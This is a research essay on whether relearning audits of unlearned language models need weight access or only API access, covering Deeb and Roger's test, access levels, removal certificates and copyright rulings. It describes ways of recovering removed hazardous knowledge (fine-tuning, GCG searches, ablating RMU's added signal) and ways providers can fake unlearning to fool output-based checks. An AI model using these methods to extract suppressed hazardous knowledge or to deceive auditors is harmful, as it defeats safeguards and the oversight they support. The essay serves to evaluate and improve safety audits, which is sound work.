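# Matching relearning audits to the access attackers have to closed-weight AI models

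## Unlearning, relearning and access to a model's weights

A relearning audit tests whether knowledge that a developer has tried to remove from an AI model comes back after a little further training. Researchers mostly run it on open-weight models, which anyone may download, run and change. Outsiders can reach closed-weight models only through the provider's own service. People disagree about what role the audit should have in overseeing closed-weight models, because it requires some way of training the model and providers limit that kind of access. Some argue that an auditor of a closed model needs no more access than the public has.

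A large language model consists of a very long list of numbers, its weights, and fixed rules for combining those numbers with the text a user types. The weights start as random values. During training, a program feeds the model text, compares the model's prediction of the next word with the word that actually follows, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After enough repetitions, the weights determine everything the model can do. A fact, such as the year a king took the throne, is spread across many weights, which also encode other facts. Fine-tuning continues this procedure later with a smaller and more deliberately chosen set of examples.

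Unlearning changes a trained model so that it no longer has, or no longer shows, some chosen knowledge: a person's private details, the text of a novel, the methods of a bioweapons laboratory. The clean way to do this would be to train the model again from nothing with the offending data left out, which costs far too much at the size of current models. Developers therefore alter the finished model. They pick a forget set, the data or questions that represent the knowledge to be removed, and a retain set, which represents what the model should keep. A simple method called gradient difference then runs training backwards on one and forwards on the other, minimising

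Loss = −Loss(forget set) + α × Loss(retain set),

where α sets how much weight the developer gives to keeping the rest of the model intact. Another widely studied method, RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), scrambles the model's internal activity when it processes hazardous text and leaves that activity alone on harmless text.

Providers of closed models have their own reason to want unlearning. A model trained to refuse dangerous questions still has the answers, and users find phrasings, known as jailbreaks, that get past the refusal. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, argued that a provider could unlearn hazardous knowledge before serving the model, so that even a successful jailbreak could not extract it. This argument depends on unlearning actually removing the knowledge.

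### Hidden knowledge and removed knowledge

A model can stop answering because of removal, where the knowledge is no longer in the weights, or suppression, where the weights still contain the knowledge but something learned later keeps it out of the answers. The two look the same under ordinary questioning.

Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, trained a model on the Harry Potter books and then unlearned that text. When asked which character campaigns for the rights of house-elves, the unlearned model answered "Emily". They then fine-tuned it on passages from the books, after removing every sentence that contained "Hermione" or "Granger", and the model answered "Hermione Granger". The name was not in the fine-tuning text, so it must have survived the unlearning.

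Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, put the distinction in exact terms. Take a question nobody could answer by general good sense, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. Let Y be the answer, θ the weights after training, and U(θ) the weights after unlearning. Unlearning has removed the fact if and only if

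I(U(θ); Y) = 0,

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. In words: had the true answer been 1949, the weights after unlearning would not be predictably different. This is a demanding standard, and nobody can compute it directly for a real model. A relearning audit is a practical stand-in.

### How a relearning audit runs

The tester first asks the model questions from the forget set, before and after unlearning, and records the share it answers correctly. Much of the research uses WMDP, a benchmark by Li and colleagues with 4,157 multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. Each question has four options, so a model that guesses blindly scores about 25%, which is the baseline for reading the results. Li and colleagues note that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but a high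 score does not show that a model can combine what it knows into a working plan.

The tester then briefly fine-tunes the model on a small set of examples and asks the same questions again. Scores can rise sharply. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, cite an experiment by Łucki and colleagues on WMDP's biology questions. The model scored 64.4% before unlearning with RMU and 29.9% afterwards. Training on five examples from the retain set, which could hardly contain the answers to nearly 1,300 questions, brought the score back to 62.4%.

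Training can also teach a model new material, so a rise in its score does not by itself show that it has recovered old knowledge. Feng and colleagues showed this with Phi-1.5, a small model released before the benchmark they used existed. They fine-tuned it on 100, 200 and 500 questions about invented authors, then tested it on other questions from the same collection. Its accuracy rose significantly even though it had never seen the material, apparently because the questions shared patterns it could learn. A tester who looked only at the rise would have wrongly reported that the model had hidden knowledge.

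So the audit needs a comparison: a model never taught the material, given exactly the same fine-tuning. What matters is the difference between the two, the excess recovery:

excess recovery = score of the unlearned model after the attack − score of the never-taught model after the same attack.

*From Dormant to Deleted* (Siddiqui, 2025) found that a model retrained without the forget set stayed at 50% accuracy under relearning, while unlearned models recovered. Perfect removal in that experiment therefore meant staying at 50%, not falling below it. Developers seldom have a retrained version of a large commercial model to compare against, because they use unlearning to avoid the cost of retraining.

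A relearning test that recovers little needs to be interpreted as carefully as one that recovers a lot. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) varied the attack and found that too small a learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) recovered nothing, while too large a one wrecked the model. With one common training algorithm, no unlearned model regained anything, which showed only that the attack was weak. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) attacked eleven models and found that the RMU model regained about 27 percentage points, but some of the models that regained little did so because unlearning had already ruined their general behaviour. Testers therefore have to check that a model still works before concluding that it resists relearning.

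Some researchers measure how quickly the knowledge returns instead of how much of it returns, but speed is a poor guide to removal. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, constructed a case in which the model's output carries no information about the answers, yet a single training step restores the target behaviour. They also slowed recovery without removing any knowledge, in a model trained on unfiltered data that included hazardous biology. They multiplied one group of its weights by a constant and divided a matching group by the same constant, which leaves every answer unchanged. The median number of training steps the model needed to reach 60% accuracy on the attack's own training questions rose from 125 to 225.

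### Deeb and Roger's test

Deeb and Roger designed a 2024 experiment to distinguish recovered knowledge from new learning. They collected facts that are independent of one another, so that knowing some doesn't help in guessing the rest. For example, knowing that Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1975 doesn't help someone guess when Pac-Man came out. They unlearned all the facts, split them at random, fine-tuned the model on one part and tested it only on the other. The fine-tuning should undo any general tendency to withhold such facts, but it cannot supply the held-out answers, so if those answers come back, they were still in the weights. A model that was never taught the facts should gain almost nothing on the held-out part, so the design makes up for much of what is lost when no such model is available for comparison.

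Deeb and Roger ran it mainly on Llama 3 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, with four collections of facts: twentieth-century events and their years, general academic questions, a version of WMDP, and randomly generated birthdays. Many WMDP questions overlap, so they kept only 785 of its 3,260 questions on biology and cybersecurity. Each run used 628 facts for fine-tuning and 157 for testing. They used plain sentences for unlearning and multiple-choice questions for fine-tuning and testing, so a method could not pass merely by making the model worse at one format. Besides gradient difference and RMU, they tried training the model on wrong answers. They counted a method's results only at settings where accuracy on the retained material fell by no more than 5%.

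They ran the attack at six learning rates, with up to six passes through the training facts, and kept the best score. The recovery rate is the unlearned model's accuracy after this retraining divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. For knowledge that Llama had learned in its main training, the rate was at least 88% with every unlearning method. Stronger unlearning did not help much. With RMU on the historical dates, accuracy on the held-out facts recovered even at a strength that reduced accuracy on the retained knowledge to 25%, the level of guessing.

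The recovery rate does not subtract the score expected from chance. If the original model scores 70% on four-option questions, a model that answers at random still has a recovery rate of about 36%. A rate of 88% is well above that, but rates in the thirties may mean no recovery at all.

This matters for the birthdays, the only dataset Deeb and Roger had to teach the model by fine-tuning before unlearning it. RMU again failed, with a high recovery rate, while the rates for the other two methods were under 35%. Deeb and Roger suspect that knowledge added by fine-tuning is more superficial and easier to erase, which would make unlearning look more effective in such experiments than it is. Small flaws in the dataset can evidently reverse the result too. The first version accidentally gave a few names more than one birthday, and the attack recovered the information. After Deeb and Roger replaced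 the duplicates, the attack mostly failed.

As a baseline, Deeb and Roger ran the same attack on Llama without any birthday training, and its accuracy reached at most 31.2%, slightly above chance. They then built a model in which they could be sure the knowledge was hidden. They taught it birthdays by adjusting only the first half of its layers, then made it unlearn some of them by adjusting only the second half, which left the layers containing the facts unchanged. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell to 35%. The attack raised it to 83%, an excess recovery of roughly 52 points over the never-taught model.

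The test is better at detecting failed unlearning than at confirming success. Deeb and Roger point out that a method might hide each fact in a separate part of the network. Retraining on some facts would then not bring out the others, and the model would pass even though it still contained all of them. The test also covers only facts, because nobody can divide a skill such as writing code into independent pieces. Running it takes a lot of compute, since every verdict requires a search over training settings.

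The 88% figure applies to methods from 2024. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, ran the same kind of test with the historical dates. RMU rose from 33.0% back to 64.3%, compared with 68.4% for the original model, but the newest combinations of methods ended at only 30.9% and 33.7%. That is a large improvement, though Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, found no method in their survey that achieves true forgetting.

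### From prompting to holding the weights

All of these experiments require someone to train the model, and people outside the developer differ greatly in how far they can do that. Most can only prompt it. Some providers also run a fine-tuning API, a service in which customers submit training data and the provider trains and hosts the changed model. Customers can prompt the new model but never receive its weights. Someone who holds the weights can choose the training algorithm, the learning rate, the number of passes through the data and the quantity being minimised, restart training as often as the budget allows, and inspect the model's internal activity along the way. Hu and colleagues describe both attackers who have the weights and attackers who have only a fine-tuning service.

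The usual terms for levels of access to a model come from software testing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) defines black-box access as the ability to send inputs and study the outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the inner workings, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. White-box access is full access to the system, including its weights and the ability to fine-tune it.

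Papers disagree about whether fine-tuning through a service counts as grey-box access. Casper and colleagues list fine-tuning among the techniques that grey-box access does not allow. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) count fine-tuning on one's own data as grey-box, and reserve white-box for testers who can also specify the loss function, the formula that training tries to minimise. Shankar and colleagues use "gray-box" to describe an attacker who knows facts about the model, such as its architecture. Two people who agree that an audit should be grey-box may therefore have different audits in mind, so it is safer to name what the tester can do.

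In an API-only audit, the auditor works through the provider's service, by prompting the model and, where the provider offers it, fine-tuning it. In a weight-level audit, the auditor can train the model freely. The weights can stay on the developer's machines if the auditor has what Casper and colleagues call de facto white-box access, which means being able to run any procedure on the model indirectly but not copy its weights. The auditor could then search over learning rates and training algorithms, as Deeb and Roger did.

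## The argument that an audit need only match the attacker

Customers of a closed-weight model cannot run the kind of search that Deeb and Roger ran, because the provider controls how the training works and does not share the model's internal activity. Some people conclude that an auditor does not need to run it either. The question matters most when a provider issues a removal certificate, in which it states to a regulator, a customer or the public that certain knowledge is no longer in a model or that nobody can extract it. If the certificate is meant to protect people from misuse, the auditor arguably needs to try only the methods available to someone who would misuse the model.

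Laid out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. The purpose of the certificate is to limit what attackers can recover from the model.
2. Attackers of a closed-weight model can act only through the provider's service.
3. An auditor who uses the same service can find whatever those attackers can find.
4. Attackers' access will not widen while people rely on the certificate.

Therefore an API-only audit is enough.

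The conclusion follows if all four premises hold. Suppose an API-only audit recovers almost nothing. By premise 3, attackers who use the service will also recover almost nothing. Premise 2 rules out any other kind of attacker, and premise 4 means the result still holds when someone later relies on it. By premise 1, the certificate doesn't have to establish anything more.

The argument needs every premise. Without premise 1, the certificate might state that the weights no longer contain the knowledge, which no amount of evidence about customers could prove. Premise 2 fails if someone steals the weights. Premise 3 fails if attackers are more skilled or more patient than the auditor, even though both use the same service. And if the provider later opens up the model, the audit no longer matches the access attackers have.

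Authors usually state only the second premise. Security papers customarily include a threat model, which describes who might attack and with what access, resources and aim, and "API access only" is a common entry. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends that developers who claim their safeguards work also name the attackers they have in mind and any assumptions they make, and that they repeat the assessment regularly, since new jailbreaks appear. A provider that followed this advice would have to put premises 2 and 4 in writing. But the guidance does not cover protection against theft of the model, so premise 2 would still need support from elsewhere.

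### Who has reasoned this way

Li and colleagues designed CUT, an unlearning method that was a forerunner of RMU, for providers that keep their weights private. They assumed an attacker could see the model's answers and the scores it uses to choose each word, but not its internal activity, so they mainly measured accuracy on the WMDP questions. CUT worked by this measure, lowering accuracy on the biology questions from 65.5% to 29.3% for the open-weight model Zephyr-7B and from 76.3% to 30.9% for the larger Yi-34B.

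Li and colleagues also ran two harsher tests for hidden knowledge. They trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict the right answer from the model's internal activity, and it did only slightly better than guessing. They also used GCG, which searches for a string of characters that, when added to a question, makes a model answer it. GCG got past the original Yi-34B's refusals in fewer than 50 steps, while the unlearned version still produced gibberish after 2,500. The GCG test covered only two questions, one on biology and one on cybersecurity.

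The result in their appendix was very different. Another unlearned model, Mistral-7B, regained its performance on the cybersecurity questions when they fine-tuned it on cybersecurity text until its error levelled off. It is unclear which text they used, because the body of the appendix gives the retain set and the figure caption gives the forget set, which could have taught the model some answers afresh. Li and colleagues concluded that their method does not stop relearning. They treated this as a problem for open-weight models, outside their closed-source threat model, and left it to future research.

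Some customers of closed models can fine-tune them too, which complicates this argument. Li and colleagues listed malicious fine-tuning through an API among the dangers that unlearning reduces. Nathaniel Li, a co-author, later explained in a forum reply that the customer fine-tunes the original model, and the provider can then apply unlearning to the result before serving it. The customer never trains the unlearned model, so a test that fine-tunes the unlearned model would not match the attack. Li added that the paper had examined only probes and GCG for this attacker. The reply therefore describes a defence that a provider could adopt, but gives no evidence of how well it works.

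Li was answering a post by Arditi (2024), *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*. Arditi compared the internal activity of the original and unlearned versions of Zephyr-7B on hazardous text, estimated the direction of the signal that RMU adds to scramble that activity, and blocked the signal. This restored about 71% of the accuracy that the model had lost on WMDP's biology questions and about 45% of what it had lost on cybersecurity. A customer with only API access couldn't run this test, because it requires the original model and access to internal activity. Li still welcomed the test as a check against a broader set of attackers.

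Thaker, Maurya and colleagues (2024), in *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs*, made the assumption about access more explicit. They studied guardrails, which are instructions added to a prompt and filters that check a model's inputs or outputs. They assumed an "honest but curious" attacker who has only API access, asks about the forgotten subject in ordinary ways and does not try to jailbreak the model. They argued that changing the model's output can be enough against such an attacker. They also came close to stating premise 4 when they pointed out that unlearning private data makes sense only if the provider has not released a model that contains it, because nobody can withdraw the data from copies already in circulation.

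Thaker and colleagues applied the same reasoning to testing. One established test checks whether an unlearned model is statistically close to a model retrained without the data, though no customer would have both models. The researchers allowed that the test might be useful for strict auditing, but warned that it could miss practical methods that are highly effective against realistic adversaries.

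Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues (2025), in *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning*, extended this reasoning to relearning attacks, arguing that they are harder to mount through an API, particularly if the provider restricts extensive fine-tuning or monitors queries. This is plausible, but they did not measure how much harder the attacks become. In their experiment, they fine-tuned a small Google model, Gemma 2 2B, for ten passes over the WMDP biology test questions, which someone who can only send queries could not do.

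Other researchers associate relearning with open weights without arguing the point. Xiao and colleagues call it the most practically relevant threat for open-weight models, and *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) presents it as an additional problem that arises when a developer releases a model's parameters. Neither claim implies that closed models are safe from it. None of these researchers proposes a rule for certificates. They were choosing threat models for their research, and that choice does not establish what an auditor may leave out.

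### What a harsher test can get wrong

The best reason to match the audit to the attacker is that a test no attacker could run may fail a model that is safe as deployed. Filters are the clearest example. Thaker and colleagues took a model trained on facts about invented authors and tried to make it "forget" two of them by withholding any answer that contained their names. On that small set, the filter blocked every answer it should have blocked and let every other correct answer through. The weights had not changed, so an auditor who trained or questioned the model without the filter would correctly find that it still held all the information about the two authors, even though a customer using the filtered model would have learned none of it.

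The example also shows how much the argument depends on describing the attacker correctly. A determined customer could probably defeat a list of names by asking for an answer that leaves the name out, but Thaker and colleagues excluded such customers from the start.

Muhamed and colleagues tested a sturdier defence of the same kind. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a separate small network that breaks a model's internal activity into many components, only a few of which are active at any moment. The system identifies components associated with the forget set and measures how much of an incoming text activates them. It sets those components to a large negative value only if that measure exceeds a threshold. This stops the model from using the knowledge.

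Fine-tuning an RMU model without this system quickly raised its score on the biology questions, which eventually passed that of the original model given the same fine-tuning. When the system was on while the RMU model answered questions, the score stayed near 25% throughout. The system protected a model that had not undergone RMU less well, and that model's score rose slowly during fine-tuning. A provider can keep such a system running on its own servers, but someone who held the weights could leave it out. An audit of the weights alone would therefore miss a protection that applies to every customer.

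Wrongly failing a model also does harm. In the experiments by Li and colleagues, unlearning hazardous biology also reduced Zephyr-7B's score on a general virology exam from 52.4% to 22.9%, slightly below chance. Its score on computer security fell from 63% to 50%. A provider that had to pass a harsher test would probably have to remove more knowledge, and students and defenders would lose more that is useful to them, to prevent an attack that nobody could carry out.

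Deeper tests also take a lot of computation. The 2,500 steps of GCG that Li and colleagues ran took more than seven hours on a high-end processor. Thaker and colleagues left one type of privacy attack out of their evaluation because it would have taken too much computation on large forget sets. An API-only audit fits existing practice since, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), most third-party evaluations rely on black-box access.

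Giving auditors more access can also put the developer's secrets at risk. In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) consulted 39 experts for a project that Google supported. They identified seven kinds of security risk in giving outsiders access to closed models, including theft of the model, reconstruction of its capabilities, compromised login credentials and access that persists after it should have ended. An audit intended to reduce misuse could in principle leak the weights to someone who would misuse them. Hurel and colleagues still consider outside evaluation essential, and they propose security controls to make deeper access possible.

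Matching tests to realistic attackers is an established idea in privacy research. *Membership Inference Attacks on Large-Scale Models* (2025) surveys attacks that try to determine whether a particular record was in a model's training data, and treats full access to the model as an impractical way to simulate real attacks. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026), which concerns a training method that adds noise to protect privacy, focuses on the setting that researchers have recently considered closest to practice, though it also examines stronger attacks. But the auditor in that setting still sees the final weights, so privacy researchers do not always take "realistic" to mean access only through an API.

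Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for AI must draw out a model's capabilities with methods that match both the abilities of potential misusers and the model's expected use, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). This rule supports the general principle behind the argument. But the methods must also be at least state of the art, and the examples given include fine-tuning, so the rule sets a minimum for the tester's effort and does not limit the tester to a customer's access.

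An audit that matches the attacker's access can still be strict. *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* (2025) assumes a deliberately weak attacker of a closed model, who asks simple questions in various formats and uses no optimisation or other tricks. Existing unlearning methods struggled even against this attacker. An API-only audit could therefore catch many failures, and an auditor who found one could refuse the certificate without access to the weights.

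### Excess recovery depends on access and budget

Writing excess recovery as a function of what the attacker can do makes the disagreement clearer. Let *a* be the attacker's access and *b* the budget, which covers training examples, training steps, queries and money. For any attack *x*, let S_unlearned(*x*) be the unlearned model's score after the attack and S_never-taught(*x*) the never-taught model's score after the same attack. Then

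E(*a*, *b*) = the largest value of [S_unlearned(*x*) − S_never-taught(*x*)] over every attack *x* that *a* and *b* allow.

Any published relearning result estimates this function at one level of access and one budget. For example, *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning* (2025) distinguishes between attackers who see only text from a hosted API and attackers who download the weights and fine-tune them. It limits the second group to 400 training examples and 150 steps. A different limit could produce a different result for the same model.

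Wider access or a larger budget only adds possible attacks, so E cannot fall. Someone with the weights can do anything to the model that a customer can. If E is small at weight level, it must therefore also be small through the API for the same budget, provided the tester has found the best attack. But a large E at weight level does not establish how much, if anything, a customer could recover, so a failed weight-level audit cannot by itself show that a closed model is unsafe as deployed.

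In an invented example, a model scores 25% on four-option questions after unlearning. An attack through the API raises the score to 35%, and unrestricted training of the weights raises it to 65%. A model that was never taught the material reaches 30% under either attack.

| Attack (invented numbers) | Unlearned model | Never-taught model | Excess recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through the API | 35% | 30% | 5 points |
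| Training the weights | 65% | 30% | 35 points |

The API attack raises the score by 10 points, but only 5 count as excess because the never-taught model reaches 30%. Whether an auditor could detect a 5-point excess depends on the number of test questions. With 157 questions, as in Deeb and Roger's runs, the standard error of the difference between two such scores is about 5 points if the errors are independent, so the excess would be hard to distinguish from zero. With about 1,300 questions, the standard error falls to roughly 2 points. The 35-point excess would be detectable with either number of questions.

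Suppose the certificate allows an excess of up to 10 points. The model passes if the auditor assumes attackers have only API access and fails if the auditor assumes they have the weights. Both measurements can be correct, so repeating them more carefully would not settle which one belongs on the certificate. That depends on what the certificate promises and on whether attackers will be confined to the API for as long as people rely on the certificate.

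## What a removal certificate claims

The argument's first premise is that a removal certificate exists to limit what attackers can recover from a model. Whether that is so depends on what the certificate promises. A provider that announces it has removed some knowledge could be making any of three claims:

- the service claim: nobody can get the knowledge from the deployed service;
- the weights claim: the model's weights no longer hold the knowledge;
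- the retraining claim: the model is equivalent to one trained from the start without the forget set.

One of these claims can be true while another is false. The filter that Thaker and colleagues tested hid two invented authors from ordinary customers but left the weights unchanged. Or suppose a newspaper asks a provider to remove its report of a coronation, and the provider retrains the model without it. The retraining claim is true, but the model can still give any customer the date of the coronation, because other newspapers in the training data reported it. A provider might also erase a subject so crudely that the model writes gibberish whenever the subject comes up. The weights claim could then be true and the retraining claim false, because a model trained without the subject would probably make an ordinary wrong guess.

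Only the service claim involves an attacker. To test it, an auditor has to know what the service lets customers do and how much effort they would spend, so the claim amounts to a limit on excess recovery for API access and a stated budget. Deeb and Roger's definition of removal depends only on what the weights contain, and the retraining claim compares two ways of producing a model. Keeping the weights private therefore doesn't affect whether either of those two claims is true.

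### What answers from the service can prove

An auditor with only API access can refute all three claims. If a model recites a long passage that appeared only in the forget set, its weights must still hold the passage, and a model retrained without it would almost never produce the same words. The auditor only has to check that the service did not look the passage up on the web.

A clean result proves much less, because either suppression or removal can produce it. Even models with matching outputs can relearn the material at different speeds. Extensive API testing can support the service claim, at least against attackers no more capable than the tester, but it cannot establish whether the weights still contain the material.

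A dishonest provider can exploit this gap. In *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026) built two ways of faking unlearning in image classifiers. For a request to forget a whole category, they retrained only the last layer, which turns the model's internal activity into a label, so that the model gave confused answers for that category. For a request to forget particular images, they left the model unchanged and kept a list of the images. When one of them arrived, the system returned the prediction for a similar image that the model had never trained on. Tests based only on outputs accepted the fakes 97.0% of the time for categories and 97.7% for individual images.

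The second trick is a filter, much like the one Thaker and colleagues defended. It is deceptive only because of the claim attached to it. A provider that promised to block those exact images in its service would be telling the truth.

Zhou and colleagues propose checking the model's internal activity instead. Their verifier runs the original and unlearned models on the forgotten images and on similar images that the model should still know. It passes the unlearned model if, by at least two of four measures, internal activity has changed distinctly more on the forgotten images. It rejected more than 99% of the fakes. But a change in internal activity doesn't show that the knowledge has been removed. RMU scrambles internal activity, so an RMU model would probably pass a test of this kind, even though relearning brings the knowledge back. The verifier also relies on the provider to submit the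 model it deploys.

### Proving equivalence to a retrained model

Researchers who want a mathematical guarantee usually choose the retraining claim. Some of the choices made in training are random, so one procedure can produce many different models, and the guarantee concerns how likely each of them is. Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, use the standard definition. For every set *S* of possible models,

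Pr[unlearned model is in *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[retrained model is in *S*] + δ,

and the same must hold with the two models swapped. If ε and δ are both zero, the two procedures are statistically identical. If δ is zero and ε is 1, no outcome can be more than about 2.7 times as likely under one procedure as under the other. At ε = 50 the permitted ratio is about 5 × 10²¹, which guarantees nothing of practical value.

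Sarmasarkar and colleagues' audit tests whether an unlearning method meets its claimed ε. The auditor divides some of the data into batches, picks half of them at random, trains a model on those batches together with the retained data, and then applies the unlearning method to remove them. The auditor then uses the unlearned model to guess which batches were in the training data, and may abstain on doubtful ones. Random guesses would be right half the time, so accuracy above that over many repetitions gives a lower bound on ε. Sarmasarkar and colleagues ran the audit on an image dataset and on text by Shakespeare. The lower bounds were very small for methods with a proven guarantee, but often exceeded 50 for methods without one, such as running training backwards on the forget set.

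A high lower bound refutes the claim, but a low one shows only that this attack found little. The auditor must also run training and unlearning many times, while a customer of a closed service sees only one finished model. Even the provider could hardly afford the repetitions for a large commercial model. The proofs seldom cover such models either, because most assume that the training error is bowl-shaped with a single lowest point, which is not true of large neural networks. Only a few recent methods do without that assumption.

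*Governing AI Forgetting* (Lin, Ding and colleagues, 2026) defines legal compliance by the same ε. A regulator can check that a company has deleted a database record by searching for it, but has to estimate ε from tests that sometimes err. In the paper's model, the auditor runs several independent tests and fails the company if it fails any of them. Suppose, for illustration, that each test has a 10% chance of catching a company that ignored a deletion request and a 1% chance of wrongly failing one that complied. Twenty tests would catch the noncompliant company about 88% of the time, but would also fail the compliant one about 18% of the time.

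The company in this model has a reason to cheat because its performance loss is proportional to 1/ε, so halving ε doubles the loss. An auditor checking the retraining claim therefore has to guard against the company, which holds the weights and controls the outputs, regardless of what access outside attackers have.

### Matching the depth of removal to the threat

Shankar and colleagues, in their July 2026 survey of unlearning as a cyber defence, make the most explicit attempt to derive the necessary kind of removal from the attacker's access. They distinguish three depths. Behavioural suppression means that the model stops producing the material under ordinary prompting. Representation-level attenuation means that the material's influence on the model's internal activity is weaker, though an attacker may still recover part of it. True forgetting means that the model behaves like one retrained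 without the forget set and that its internal activity carries no trace of the data, which combines the weights claim with the retraining claim. The survey then assigns each threat a minimum depth:

| Threat | Attacker's access | Minimum depth of removal |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised personal data | Grey-box (membership inference, relearning) | Representation-level attenuation |
| Hazardous knowledge | Black-box to white-box | True forgetting |
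| Copyrighted text | Black-box (verbatim extraction) | Behavioural suppression |
| False associations behind invented answers | Black-box (ordinary use) | Representation-level attenuation |
| Backdoors planted in the training data | White-box | True forgetting |

This seems to support matching the audit to the attacker. Copyright needs only the shallowest defence because the opponent only sends queries, while hazardous knowledge needs the deepest because some attackers may hold the weights. But Shankar and colleagues do not accept that suppression is enough for hazardous knowledge just because nobody outside the provider holds a closed model's weights. They consider suppression adequate against casual prompting but not against someone who searches systematically for a prompt that works, which requires only black-box access.

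Other rows do not follow from the attacker's access. Invented answers reach ordinary users, who have the least access, yet the table requires more than suppression because there is no particular training example to remove. A backdoor is a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave. The table lists its attacker as white-box because whoever planted the trigger knows it, but anyone who knows a trigger phrase can type it into a closed service. The row for personal data lists relearning as a grey-box attack, but the survey's grey-box attacker only knows facts about the model, and knowing a closed model's architecture does not let anyone train it. The row makes sense for open-weight models, or for a service that offers fine-tuning.

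The copyright row is the most doubtful because it assumes that the only harm is a customer seeing the text. Shankar and colleagues describe the opponent as someone who can demonstrate verbatim reproduction, which exposes the provider to a lawsuit. If the weights count as a copy, a provider can infringe copyright even if nobody is shown the text.

### Two courts on whether weights contain copies

Two courts addressed that possibility within a week of each other in November 2025. In Munich, GEMA, which manages rights for music authors, had sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs. Both sides agreed that OpenAI had used the lyrics to train GPT-4 and GPT-4o. OpenAI argued that its models hold statistical patterns, not texts, and that GEMA should have to identify where in the model the lyrics were. The court rejected this, according to Mondaq's *The Historic Ruling Of The Regional Court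 In Munich*. It considered it enough that simple requests, such as asking for a song's lyrics by title, had produced large parts of the lyrics almost unchanged.

According to the headnotes to the official text, LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), a court may establish memorisation by comparing the original work with the output of a simple prompt. Such memorisation in the model is itself a reproduction under German copyright law, because the model fixes the work in physical form and people can make it perceptible again by indirect means. Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI*, describes two acts of reproduction in the ruling, one inside the model and one when the service delivers the lyrics to a user. An output filter would prevent only the second. According to Hogan Lovells'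 *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*, the court's order also forbids OpenAI to store the lyrics on any infrastructure in Germany.

On this reasoning, the survey's answer for copyright is wrong wherever the law treats the weights as a copy. GEMA had only a customer's access, but used it to prove a fact about the weights. Better suppression might have deprived GEMA of its evidence and so lowered OpenAI's risk of losing, but it would not have made a weights claim true.

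It is less clear how much effort it can take to extract a text before the model no longer counts as containing it. TechnoLlama's *Victory for GEMA in Germany against OpenAI* interprets the ruling as requiring only that suitable tools can make the work perceptible again with some probability. If fine-tuning counted as such a tool, a relearning audit could be evidence of copying even if no prompt extracts the text. The case did not depend on this, because the model produced the lyrics in response to simple questions.

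*Lost in (incidental) memorization*, a guest post on the ruling, objects that being able to reproduce a work does not automatically mean storing it in a relevant sense. The post points out that the court relied partly on short fragments, including a chorus of 25 words, and cites an estimate that language models store only about 3.6 bits per weight. The objection about fragments is somewhat persuasive, since a model might guess a short, predictable line. The storage estimate is less persuasive, because at that rate a model with eight billion weights could hold about 3.6 gigabytes, a tiny fraction of its training text but far more than nine songs need.

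OpenAI has appealed, arguing that the judgment misunderstands how models work, as Deutschlandfunk's *ChatGPT-Firma geht gegen Urteil zu Nutzung von Liedtexten* (2026) reported in April. On 31 July 2026, while that appeal was pending, the same chamber applied its reasoning to Suno, whose AI model generates songs. According to DATEV's *Urteil GEMA gegen SUNO*, GEMA had typed in each song's lyrics, title and style but nothing about its melody, harmony or rhythm. The outputs were still recognisably the original music. The court ruled out coincidence because the works were too long and complex, and concluded that the models contained them. That judgment is not final either.

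The High Court in London reached the opposite conclusion in a case that the picture agency Getty Images brought against Stability AI over the image generator Stable Diffusion. On 4 November 2025 it held that the model's weights "do not store an infringing copy" (quoted in Wiggin, 2025). The judge regarded the weights as the product of patterns and features learned in training.

The two judgments conflict less than they seem to, because GEMA and Getty argued different things. GEMA said that the model contained the lyrics. Getty argued that Stable Diffusion was an infringing copy because of how Stability had made it. William Fry's *Getty Images v Stability AI* points out that Getty never claimed the model stores Getty's pictures. Getty has taken its argument to the Court of Appeal, which was due to hear it in November 2026. According to Tobitt (2025), the judge who gave permission to appeal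 said the point had "potentially far-reaching ramifications for AI models".

If Getty wins, unlearning may be of little use against such a claim. Removing something from a model's weights does not change how the model was trained, so even a perfect weights claim might be no defence, and only a model trained without the pictures would clearly be safe. Closed models might escape for a different reason. Taylor Wessing (2026) notes that Stability brings the weights into the United Kingdom only when people download the model, because the web version runs on servers abroad, and presumes that the hosted version would not infringe. The location of the servers would protect that version, however much its customers could extract.

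Suppression had a use in the London case. Getty had also complained about pictures that Stable Diffusion produced, and says it dropped that complaint because Stability agreed to block the prompts involved. Mondaq's *Getty Images vs. Stability AI* doubts that this was the main reason, since blocking a limited number of prompts is a small victory. Still, an audit through the service would be the right way to check such a promise, because it concerns only what users can obtain.

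### When a model counts as anonymous

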